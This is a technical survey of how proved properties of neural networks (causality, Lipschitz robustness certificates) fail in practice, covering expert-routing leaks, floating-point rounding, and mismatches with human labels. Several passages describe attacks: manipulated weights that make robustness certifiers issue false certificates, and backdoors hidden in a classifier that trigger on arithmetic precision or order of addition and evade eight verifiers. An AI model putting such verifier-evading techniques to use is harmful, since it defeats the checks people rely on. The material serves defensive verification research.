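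Comparing two runs tests only one change to one text. Some leaks appear only when a changed token pushes a score past a cutoff, so a careful test would use many texts and change tokens at several positions. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) replaces all the tokens after a chosen position and also compares the full run with a run on the prefix alone.

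### Leaks outside attention

Any statistic computed over the whole text can break causality. For example, a layer that subtracts the average over all positions turns (1, 2, 6) into (−2, −1, 3). If the last value changes to 9, the result is (−3, −2, 5), so both earlier outputs change. Standard layer normalization preserves causality because it uses only the numbers at one position. The alias-free vision transformer of Michaeli and Soudry normalizes with one scale for the whole layer, which helps it handle shifted images but would leak information from later tokens in a language model.

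*Efficient Language Modeling with Sparse all-MLP* (2022) describes a similar problem in a network that divides its features among several subnetworks. The usual routing formula would multiply a trained weight vector by one feature's values across the whole sentence, including future tokens. One of the paper's solutions is to fix which features go to each subnetwork, so the assignment does not depend on the text.

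Models that summarize blocks of tokens must also keep later tokens from reaching earlier positions through the summaries. With blocks of four and positions numbered from 0, position 5 is in the block covering positions 4 to 7. That block's summary includes tokens 6 and 7, so position 5 may use only the summary of positions 0 to 3. *Attention is Just Another Name for Coupling?* (2026) proves causality for a model of this type, and the only step in the proof that needs special care is using the previous block's summary instead of the current one's.

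Training targets can also be misaligned. The target at position $i$ should be token $i+1$. If a program uses token $i$ instead, the network can reach a loss near zero by copying its input. Changing later tokens and checking earlier outputs would not reveal this mistake, because the network is still causal. Kim and colleagues report a less obvious case from their own work, in which two alignment steps were each correct but together exposed one future token.

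All these mistakes can make a model look better during development, because they lower the training loss and, if the evaluation code has the same fault, the loss on test texts. The problem becomes visible when the model generates text by itself, so an unusually low loss combined with poor generated text is a reason to test for a leak.

*Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (2026) presents a search program that assembles networks and keeps later tokens from influencing their earlier outputs. The program does this by recording, after each operation, which values contain information from later tokens. When a network multiplies queries by keys, for example, the program marks the scores for later positions, and a following softmax can then mask them.

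### Expert routing and how much it can leak

Many large language models replace the feed-forward network in each layer with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller networks of which each token uses only a few. A trained router scores every expert for each token, and token-choice routing sends each token to its highest-scoring experts. The choice depends only on the scores at that token's position, so it preserves causality, but some experts may receive far more tokens than others.

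Expert-choice routing balances the load by giving each expert a fixed number of tokens, the ones that score highest for that expert. Suppose an expert takes two of four tokens, and their scores are (0.6, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2). It processes the first and second. If the fourth token is replaced by one that scores 0.8, the expert processes the second and fourth instead, and the output at the first position changes even if every attention mask in the model is correct. When experts select tokens from a batch of several texts, the output for one text also depends on the others.

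Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, estimated how much information this could carry. If each token uses $K$ of $N$ experts on average and $R = K/N$, the assignments in one layer have room for more than

$$K \log_2 \frac{1-R}{R}$$

bits per token. With 16 experts, two per token and nine such layers, this comes to about 50 bits. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15. The formula describes the capacity of the leak, not how much of it a trained network uses.

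To find out whether networks use it, they trained a model with 2 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and varied how many tokens the experts select from. With groups of 512 tokens, the training loss was about 10% lower than expected. With groups of 2,048 or 8,192, there was no such drop. Shuffling the tokens among groups before the selection removed the drop at 512. This is good evidence that the network was using future tokens, because shuffling keeps the groups small but removes most of the neighboring tokens from them.

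Their alternative keeps token choice and adds a bias to each expert's score when selecting experts. After every training batch, the program slightly lowers the bias of overused experts and raises that of underused ones. The biases come from earlier batches, so they carry no information about the current text. In a model with 3 billion weights, the busiest expert received 4% more tokens than average, compared with 52% for the usual method, which adds a penalty term for imbalance. Prediction was also slightly better.

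*Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps another advantage of expert choice by letting difficult tokens use more experts than easy ones. Each expert processes every token whose score exceeds a threshold. The threshold is a running average, over earlier batches, of the score that would have admitted the intended share of tokens. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 would admit the first token regardless of the fourth.

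In models with 2.4 billion weights, threshold routing reached a loss of 2.620, compared with 2.687 for token choice. Expert choice over groups of 256,000 tokens reached 2.621 when the model used thresholds for evaluation. Training with threshold routing begins with 4,000 steps of expert choice because the thresholds need time to settle, but the finished model routes each token without using later ones.

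Sun and colleagues also trained smaller models with expert choice and evaluated them with thresholds. With groups of 2,000 tokens, the loss rose from 2.874 in training to 2.910 in evaluation. With groups of 512,000, the two losses were almost equal. The gap reflects both leakage and noise, because selection within a small group only roughly approximates a stable threshold.

### Position information from the mask

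Attention without a mask or position codes treats the text as an unordered set. The causal mask breaks this symmetry because each position can use a different number of tokens. Suppose the start marker has the value 1, all other tokens have the value 0, and attention weights every visible position equally. The output at position $i$ is then $1/i$, which later layers can use as a position code. According to *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (2025), only models with several layers can do without position codes. With a single masked layer, reordering the earlier tokens doesn't change the output at the last position.

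In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) compared models with and without position codes. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The unmasked models filled in missing words instead of predicting the next one, so only values in the same column are comparable.

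| Position codes | With causal mask | Without causal mask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Fixed sine waves | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi (lower scores for distant tokens) | 12.51 | 4.00 |

With the mask, leaving out the position codes made little difference. Haviv and colleagues trained small networks to predict each token's position from the internal values of a model without codes. From the middle layers on, the predictions were about as accurate as those from the model with learned codes. The model without codes also used this information, since shuffling the earlier tokens raised its loss from about 4 to 11. The researchers conjecture that it estimates how many tokens come before each position.

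*Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) found position information in a masked transformer with random weights, so training isn't necessary for it to appear. But the mask doesn't fully replace position codes. In experiments from *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), the mask let models learn to favor the beginning of a sequence but not the end.

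### Preparing for words not yet written

The mask determines which tokens can influence an output, but not what the network computes from them. For example, it doesn't separate instructions from data. It also doesn't restrict each position to computing only what helps predict the next token. Later positions use the keys and values of earlier ones, so training can lead an earlier position to compute something that is useful only at a later one.

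Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested how often this happens. They distinguish "pre-caching", in which a position computes something useful only to later positions, from "breadcrumbs", in which the features that help at the current position also happen to help at later ones. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" networks, in which training does not use the error at one position to adjust the computation at earlier positions.

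They first built a task that rewards preparation. Each position $n$ receives a random number $x_n$ and a random switch $z_n$ that is 0 or 1, and the target is

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n.$$

Computing $\sin(10\,x_n)$ doesn't help at position $n$, but it saves work at the next ten positions. When the switch was on 30% of the time, an ordinary two-layer transformer reached a scaled loss of 0.003, while the myopic transformer reached only 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Measurements of the ordinary transformer's internal values confirmed that it computed the sine in advance.

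On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. A small GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 when it could not use earlier positions. Most of the benefit of earlier positions remained even when training did not reward preparation. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size, up to 2.8 billion weights, although those runs started from models already trained in the ordinary way.

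More direct evidence came in 2025, when Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets, in Anthropic's research series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They built a replacement model from features, which are internal patterns that a person can interpret, and traced which features contributed to each word. One couplet began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had started the second line.

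The researchers then changed these features in the original model. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model end the line with "habit" instead and choose different words leading up to it. Adding a feature for "green" could make the line end in "green". In the couplet they examined most closely, these changes altered the last word only when made at the line break. Across 25 poems, the line ended in the inserted word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan its rhymes, or the method may miss some cases.

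None of this violates the mask, because the model computes its guess about "rabbit" from the first line alone. Changing the second line would not change the model's internal values at the line break.

Later studies disagree about how common this kind of preparation is. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, note that the Anthropic evidence consists of a few examples from one closed model. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. For each pair of rhymes, they computed the average difference in a model's internal values between lines ending in one rhyme and lines ending in the other. Adding this difference at the end of the first line usually changed the rhyme of the second.

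They also gave each model its own second line without the first line or the final word. The model completed it with the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the middle words already led toward the ending. They conclude that even the smallest models plan.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used a stricter test and found less planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In their test, the planned word must also cause the model to choose preceding words that fit it. The largest model passed this test for short phrases. When asked what to call someone who handles financial records, it usually chose "an" because it was preparing to write "accountant", and suppressing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely.

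In couplets, inserting a new rhyme often changed the last word. But the words the model wrote with the insertion made the new rhyme no more likely than its original words did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models prepare the rhyme but rarely build the line around it. They did find some local preparation for short phrases such as "in the night", and it was more common in larger models.

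## Checking that the running program keeps the proved property

A deployed program can lose a property proved for its architecture because of rounding, the order in which the hardware and software add numbers, or ordinary bugs. To check the program, an engineer can restate the theorem's assumptions, compare each operation in the code with them, measure violations of the property on random and worst-case inputs, and bound the rounding error.

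### Restating the assumptions

The list of assumptions should include those that usually go unstated. A proof of shift equivariance assumes a stride of 1 and circular padding, and a proof of causality assumes that no router compares tokens at different positions. Nearly all such proofs also assume exact arithmetic, which matters more for some properties than others.

A monotone network with non-negative weights stays monotone under rounding, as long as the program adds the terms in the same order for every input and nothing overflows. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so rounded sums and rounded products with non-negative weights preserve order, and the usual induction works for the program too. In the design that adds a slope to a Lipschitz network, rounding can break monotonicity where the inner network falls as fast as its Lipschitz bound allows, because the two parts cancel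 there and a small error can make the total fall.

The causal mask is also robust, because the softmax gives later tokens a weight of exactly zero. But in floating-point arithmetic, zero times infinity is "not a number", so a value that overflows at a later position can still corrupt earlier outputs.

A Lipschitz bound proved for exact arithmetic does not hold when the network runs in floating point. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that rounding can move a network's output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. For example, if a program rounds to whole numbers, 0.499 becomes 0 and 0.501 becomes 1. The output changes 500 times as much as the input, and the ratio is larger for inputs closer together on either side of 0.5.

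### Three flaws in the GloRo code

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) introduced GloRo networks, which estimate their own Lipschitz constant and certify a prediction if its margin is large enough. The paper presents this deterministic guarantee as an advantage over randomized smoothing, whose users typically accept an error rate of about 0.1%. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote a certifier of the same kind in Dafny, a language in which a computer checks a proof that the code meets its specification. They also found three flaws in the GloRo code, each of which lets it certify predictions that an attacker can change.

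The most damaging flaw affects the estimate of each layer's spectral norm. The code repeatedly multiplies a vector by $M^{\mathsf{T}}M$, where $M$ is the weight matrix, and should rescale the result to length 1 each time. To avoid dividing by zero, it divides by the length plus $10^{-9}$. If the layer has a single weight of $10^{-5}$, the multiplication turns a vector of length 1 into one of length $10^{-10}$, which the code then rescales to length 0.09 instead of 1. Further steps shrink the vector more, so the estimated constant is too low.

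Anyone who supplies a model can exploit this. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and reached 98.45% accuracy. They then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. These changes cancelled out, so the true Lipschitz constant stayed practically the same, but the estimated constant became tiny. The GloRo code reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at radius 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the images it had certified.

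The reported figure alone should have raised suspicion, because it is only 0.03 percentage points below the ordinary accuracy even though the network was not trained to be robust.

The code also mishandles ties. For each rival class, it computes the highest score the class could reach within the radius, relative to the winner. It should exclude only the winning class from this comparison, but it excludes every class whose score equals the top score. If all the scores are equal, no rivals remain, and the code certifies the prediction at any radius. The true radius is zero, because a tie puts the input on the decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find such inputs for models trained on three image datasets.

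The last flaw comes from rounding. In a toy network with weights of about $10^{-38}$, near the lower limit of 32-bit numbers, the computed Lipschitz constant was exactly zero. The code therefore certified every output at every radius.

The certificate formula is correct, but the code either passes it a wrong constant or skips the comparison it requires. Tests on tiny networks with known answers would have caught all three flaws. Such tests could use a network with one small weight or an input that produces a tie.

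### Power iteration and Gram iteration

The estimate would still be unsafe without the $10^{-9}$. The method, called power iteration, returns $\lVert Mv \rVert / \lVert v \rVert$ for the current vector $v$. The spectral norm is the largest value this ratio can take, so power iteration can only approach it from below.

Suppose $M$ leaves the first coordinate unchanged and halves the second. Its spectral norm is 1. If power iteration starts from the vector (0, 1), every step returns 0.5, because the vector has no component in the direction that $M$ stretches most. The certified radius is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz constant, so estimating a true constant of 1 as 0.5 doubles the reported radius. With a margin of 0.7, the program would report a radius of 0.99 instead of 0.49. A random starting vector almost always has some component in the direction that $M$ stretches most, but if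 that component is small, stopping early causes a similar error.

Gram iteration, from *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023), approaches the norm from above. It starts with $M_0 = M$ and computes

$$M_{k+1} = M_k^{\mathsf{T}} M_k, \qquad \lVert M \rVert \le \lVert M_k \rVert_F^{\,1/2^k} \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Each step squares all the singular values. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the largest singular value. Taking the $2^k$-th root undoes the squaring, and the largest singular value soon dominates the sum.

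The table compares the two methods on the example matrix, with power iteration starting from (0.1, 1).

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.507 | 1.118 |
| 1 | 0.595 | 1.015 |
| 2 | 0.888 | 1.0005 |
| 3 | 0.991 | 1.000001 |

Stopping Gram iteration early makes the certified radius too small, which loses some certificates but never produces a false one. If a network normalizes its weights by a power-iteration estimate, users should check its final norms with Gram iteration before relying on the bound.

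Repeated squaring soon produces extremely large or small numbers, so the program has to rescale each matrix and truncate its entries. Tobler and colleagues bounded the truncation error, added that bound to the norm, and did all of this in exact fractions. Their sound certifier certified 95.74% of MNIST test images at radius 0.3, almost as many as the 95.76% that the GloRo code certified on the same model. But it was slow. Computing the norms for a small CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours. Murray later ran the matrix products in 64-bit arithmetic, with a proved bound on the rounding error, and needed 19.5 seconds.

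### Searching for violations

Random tests catch large faults. For a Lipschitz bound, an engineer can draw pairs of inputs and compute the ratio of output change to input change. A ratio clearly above the bound shows that the program violates it. But random changes rarely point in the direction that changes the output most, so the engineer should also use gradients to search for the pair with the largest ratio, or for a nearby input with a different predicted class. If the search finds no violation, the program may still have one.

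Ordinary attacks were enough against GloRo's wrong constants. Violations caused by rounding can be much smaller, and Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, designed a special search for them. For a linear classifier with two classes, weights $w$ and offset $b$, the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is exactly

$$R = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

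If rounding makes the computed radius slightly larger than $R$, some inputs within the computed radius lie across the boundary. The search moves $x$ by the computed radius straight toward the boundary, then tries many floating-point numbers next to the point it reaches.

The attack worked in over 50% of attempts against random linear classifiers, up to 23% against linear classifiers for MNIST, and up to 15% against a neural network whose radius came from a leading verifier. These rates count an attack as successful if the length of the change is within the radius, but that length is computed in ordinary floating point and can itself be rounded down. When Jin and colleagues used a guaranteed upper bound on the length instead, the rates were lower but still above zero.

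Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the error depends on the number of inputs and operations. Some attacks still worked after Jin and colleagues subtracted 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper limit for each number and rounds the lower one down and the upper one up. The program then reports the lower limit of the radius.

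The verified certifier computes in exact fractions, which protects its own calculation from rounding errors, but the network it certifies still rounds. Murray attacked the certifier and found false certificates for all three image models it was tested on, at tiny radii between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. A search over ordinary 8-bit images at the usual radii found none.

Murray then deliberately changed the MNIST model's weights, adding $10^6$ to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and offsets do not affect the Lipschitz constant. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near $10^6$ are 0.0625 apart, so the program rounds away much of the detail in the original values. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 images at radius 0.3. For 24 of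 them, Murray found another image within that radius that the program classified differently. The same method refuted 370 certificates for CIFAR-10, 7.9% of those issued.

Nobody would arrive at such weights by normal training. But a guarantee by construction has to cover weights that an attacker chose, too.

### Bounding the rounding error

Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the ideal network and adds a separate allowance for rounding. Leaving aside overflow and extremely small numbers, one floating-point operation returns the exact result times $1 + \delta$, with $|\delta| \le u$. For 32-bit numbers, $u = 2^{-24}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. When a program adds up $n$ products, the total error is at most

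$$\gamma_n = (1+u)^n - 1$$

times the sum of the products' absolute values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, which gives $\gamma_n \approx 0.00018$.

These errors pass from layer to layer. If $D_k$ bounds the error after layer $k$, then

$$D_k = \alpha_k D_{k-1} + \beta_k,$$

where $\alpha_k$ is slightly more than the layer's spectral norm and $\beta_k$ covers the new rounding errors. The certifier also checks at every layer that no number can overflow.

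Let $m$ be the margin in real arithmetic and $\hat m$ the margin the program computes. Suppose they differ by at most $E_0$ at the input $x$ and by at most $E_1$ anywhere within distance $\varepsilon$ of it. For any $x'$ within that distance,

$$\hat m(x') \ge m(x') - E_1 \ge m(x) - \sqrt{2}L\varepsilon - E_1 \ge \hat m(x) - E_0 - \sqrt{2}L\varepsilon - E_1.$$

The prediction is safe if the last expression is positive. Compared with the ordinary certificate, the margin has to be larger by $E_0 + E_1$. (Murray uses a slightly tighter constant than $\sqrt{2}L$ for each pair of classes.)

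The worst-case allowance for rounding error is often far larger than the actual error. Before deployment, an engineer can run the same network in 64-bit arithmetic, measure how far the 32-bit values differ, and use the measurements to tighten the bound without losing soundness. The table shows the share of test inputs certified with and without this step.

| Data | Radius | Real arithmetic assumed (%) | 32-bit, worst-case allowance (%) | 32-bit, with measurements (%) |
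|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle collisions) | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |

The loss is largest on CIFAR-10 because rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and its image vectors are very large compared with the certified radius. A network with the same hidden layers lost only about one percentage point on handwritten characters.

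The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found and certified nothing on the models with altered weights. A computer has checked the proofs but not the Python program that applies them. The theory covers networks of plain layers, but not yet the fused operations and special number formats that many AI chips use.

### Verified networks that change when deployed

Murray's bound on a sum holds for any order of addition. Interval arithmetic does not offer this protection. In 32-bit arithmetic, let $\omega = 2^{24}$. The next number after $\omega$ is $\omega + 2$, so $\omega + 1$ rounds back to $\omega$. Adding from left to right,

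$$1 + 1 + \omega - \omega = 2, \qquad \omega + 1 + 1 - \omega = 0.$$

In the first order, every intermediate result is exact, so interval arithmetic returns an interval containing only 2. A computer that adds in the second order gets 0, which is outside that interval.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid backdoors in an MNIST classifier. One unit computes a sum whose result depends on the precision or the order of addition, and the network gives wrong answers when the result has a certain value. One backdoored network was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics processor, was 0.11% accurate when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% accurate in batches of ten.

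Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten missed the precision backdoor and the most carefully hidden order-dependent backdoor, although none of the eight environments they tried triggered the order-dependent one. The results show that a proof about the ideal network may not apply to the deployed one. They do not show that ordinary networks behave this way, because an attacker has to plant these backdoors. Szász and colleagues expect that sound verification will need strong assumptions about the deployment environment. If the precision, rounding rules and order of operations are fixed and known, interval arithmetic that follows the same order is sound.

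### Why batch size changes a language model's answers

The order of addition also changes in everyday use. Even when a language model always picks its highest-scoring token, the same prompt can produce different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He's September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to server load. A server processes requests from several users together, and the number that arrive at once affects the batch size, which can change the order of addition. The passage that Willison (2025) quotes adds that the problem is not specific to graphics processors.

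To use the hardware efficiently, the program divides long sums into blocks, and the best division depends on the batch size. Changing the blocks changes the order of addition, which slightly changes the scores. If the top two tokens have almost equal scores, this can change which one the program picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer can be completely different.

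Thinking Machines rewrote the three operations responsible (normalization, matrix multiplication and attention) so that each request's sums use the same blocks regardless of batch size. The rewritten versions are called batch-invariant kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, adopted them.

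The way SGLang splits long prompts also had to change. SGLang used to process up to 8,192 tokens at a time and fill each chunk as far as possible. With two prompts of 6,000 tokens each, the first chunk held all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, so the length of one user's prompt determined where SGLang cut another's. SGLang now cuts prompts only at multiples of a fixed block size.

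In one test, LMSYS cut prompts from the same long text and ran them in random batches. For the prompt with a 2,048-token prefix, 50 trials produced 10 to 18 different outputs, depending on the attention program. With the new kernels, all 50 outputs were identical. Processing took 34% longer on average with the two faster attention programs, compared with 61.5% longer in the original Thinking Machines version. At release, the feature did not support mixture-of-experts models.

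Batch invariance makes results repeatable but no more accurate, because rounding errors remain. It also helps in testing other guarantees. A causality test that compares a full text with a shortened one changes the number of terms in the sums, so a tiny difference may come from rounding rather than from later tokens affecting earlier outputs. Replacing the later tokens while keeping the length fixed mostly avoids this problem.

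### Low-precision training and quantization

Many networks train in 16-bit formats to save time and memory, and engineers often compress the finished weights further through quantization, which replaces each weight with one of a small set of values (for example, 256 values for 8-bit storage). Either step can invalidate a bound that held for the original weights.

One common training format, bfloat16, keeps only eight significant binary digits. Consider the rotation matrix

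$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose spectral norm is exactly 1. In bfloat16, 0.6 becomes 0.6016 and 0.8 becomes 0.8008, and the norm rises to about 1.0016. Over 50 such layers the product is 1.08, so a certificate that assumes a constant of 1 overstates the radius by 8%. Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt trains stably in low precision, but stable training does not establish that the stored matrices are orthogonal. The engineer should compute upper bounds on the norms of the weights as stored and use those in the certificate.

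Quantizing weights is less likely to break other properties. Rounding a non-negative weight to the nearest available value keeps it non-negative if zero is one of those values, so a monotone network stays monotone. Weight sharing is preserved if the program quantizes each shared weight once. If the program stores rotated copies of a filter and quantizes them with different scales, the copies no longer match and the symmetry becomes approximate.

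Quantizing activations also causes a problem for Lipschitz bounds, because two nearly equal values on either side of a rounding threshold end up a full step apart. The certificate therefore needs an additive allowance like Murray's. This allowance can become too large to be useful. In 16-bit floating point with 11 significant bits, $u = 2^{-11}$ and $\gamma_n$ for 3,072 inputs is about 3.5, so the error bound is more than three times the sum of the absolute products. Murray's certifier rejects the CIFAR-10 model in this format and certifies no inputs for the other models.

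This result assumes that the additions also use 16 bits. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, which causes much smaller errors. Murray leaves this case for future work. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a fixed step, so additions are exact in any order unless they overflow. According to Szász and colleagues, this form of quantization has a bounded rounding error and would allow sound verification of the deployed network.

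## Comparing the guaranteed property with what people mean

A network can have exactly the property its designer proved, even accounting for rounding errors, and still give answers that anyone would call wrong. The proofs are about distances between lists of numbers, while people care about what a picture shows or a sentence means.

### Stable predictions that are wrong

Certificates cover wrong predictions as well as right ones, so a classifier that always gives the same output has an unlimited certified radius at every input. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use such a classifier as an example in arguing that today's certificates may offer more "security theater" than security.

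Training can produce a classifier that does little better than always giving the same answer. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) trained classifiers to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, in some runs with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant. With the heaviest penalty, one classifier was right on 56.2% of sentences and had a certified accuracy of 55.7%. Always giving the same answer would score 55.7% on both measures. A classifier with a built-in Lipschitz bound of 1 was right on 65.6% of sentences, but its certified accuracy was only 10.7%. Comparing certified accuracy alone would therefore favor the first classifier, even though it had learned almost nothing.

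An input that an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate. If someone has pushed a picture of a cat well into the region the network labels "dog", the certificate is for the answer "dog". Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certified radii can use them to find adversarial examples faster, since the radii show where no change of class is possible.

Knowing the attacker's limits helps somewhat. If an attacker can move an image by at most 0.3, and the image the network receives has a certified radius of 0.49, then the original lies inside the certified ball and the attack did not change the prediction. But the network may have misclassified the original too. To certify correctness, a program would need the true answer for each input at run time, and Brau and colleagues see no current method that comes close to this.

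### Changing the picture but not the output

Every classifier has to ignore most of its input, since it reduces a photograph of 150,000 numbers to a few scores. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, asked whether networks ignore the right things. They built an invertible image classifier, with as many outputs as inputs, so that a program can run it backward from outputs to image. The first 1,000 outputs, $s$, are the class scores. The classifier makes no use of the rest, $n$. They took the scores from image A and the unused outputs from image B, and computed

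$$x = F^{-1}(s_A,\, n_B).$$

The resulting image looked like image B, but the network gave it exactly the same scores as image A for all 1,000 classes. The network was competitive for its time, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet. Adjusting the pixels step by step produced nearly the same effect with an ordinary network, ResNet-152.

These experiments put no limit on how far the image could change, so they do not bear directly on certificates. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) also note in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that an unlimited attack is trivial if only the predicted class matters, because any 3 that a network mistakes for an 8 would count as a successfully altered 8.

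### Small changes that alter the true label

Tramèr and colleagues therefore limited the change and worked with the handwritten digits of MNIST. Their main limit, $\varepsilon$, caps the change to each pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, an attacker can fade a white stroke to 0.6 and lighten the black background to 0.4. Little of the original digit remains, and the attacker can draw another within the same limit.

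For each of 100 test digits, a program looked for a similar training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts, rotations and changes of size. It then moved every pixel's value toward that image's by up to $\varepsilon$. A second version changed a small number of pixels, about 26 on average when it succeeded, by any amount. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

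Forty people each labeled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the altered digit agreed on a new label. On 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, everyone gave the same label, so careless labeling cannot explain the results.

| Limit on the change | Altered by | Digits that people relabeled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 per pixel | Program | 21 |
| 0.3 per pixel | Hand | 26 |
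| 0.4 per pixel | Program | 37 |
| 0.4 per pixel | Hand | 88 |
| Few pixels, any amount | Program | 55 |

They then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. On the 100 digits that the program had altered by up to 0.4, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, about as expected from its certificates. It agreed with people on only 63% of these digits (the paper's introduction gives 60%), and on 12% of the digits altered by hand. The proof behind the certificates is correct, but it covers images that people no longer read as the original digit. This network's certificates came from a verification method, not its architecture, but a Lipschitz certificate covering the same images would force the same errors.

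### Why no single radius works

Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that gives $x$ a different true label. If a correctly classified input has a certified radius larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the network must be wrong somewhere inside the certified ball. If the radius is smaller, the certificate doesn't cover harmless changes larger than the radius. In one of the examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. Shifting the 3 slightly to one side can change many more pixels but leaves it a 3. Any limit on the number of changed pixels that allows such a shift therefore also allows the change to a 5.

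On a benchmark with a fixed radius, a perfect classifier could score below a worse one, because it would fail to certify any image that lies closer than that radius to an image of another class.

A network can be too stable and still do well on test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a small artificial task, simplified here to two inputs. The true label is the sign of $x_1$, which is always ½ or −½. In the collected data, $x_2$ is 1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as $x_1$. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ is accurate on this data. Its prediction stays the same when each input changes by less than 1, even though a change just above ½ in $x_1$ is enough to reverse the true label. Data sets with little variation can contain many features like $x_2$. MNIST digits are all centered and upright, so testing on them does not reveal that a network is too stable.

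In the experiments, networks trained to be more robust agreed with people less often. On the relabeled digits with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time. A network trained adversarially, on images altered to fool it, never agreed with them. These percentages come from a small set of images, but the pattern also held across networks trained with limits from 0 to 0.4. Adding small shifts and rotations during training improved agreement, but networks trained with large limits still did worse than the ordinary network.

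The digit results do not directly apply to current certificates for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by a Euclidean distance of 19. The largest radius in the ImageNet results for 1-Lipschitz networks is 1, much smaller than that change.

### Later tests with people

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in the CIFAR-10 benchmark. When attacks could change each color value by up to 8/255, their best network still classified 73.7% of the test images correctly. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labeled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled it. By their criteria, 727 of these no longer fitted the original label. For 39% of the 727, most of the people chose the same label as the network.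 A certificate that covered those images would guarantee an answer that most of these people rejected.

The exact percentages are weakly supported because they come from three labelers on the research team. The limit of 8/255 per color value also allows a larger total change than it may seem to. Changing all 3,072 values by that amount moves an image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, whereas the 1-Lipschitz networks compared on CIFAR-10 had certificates at radii of 0.42 or less.

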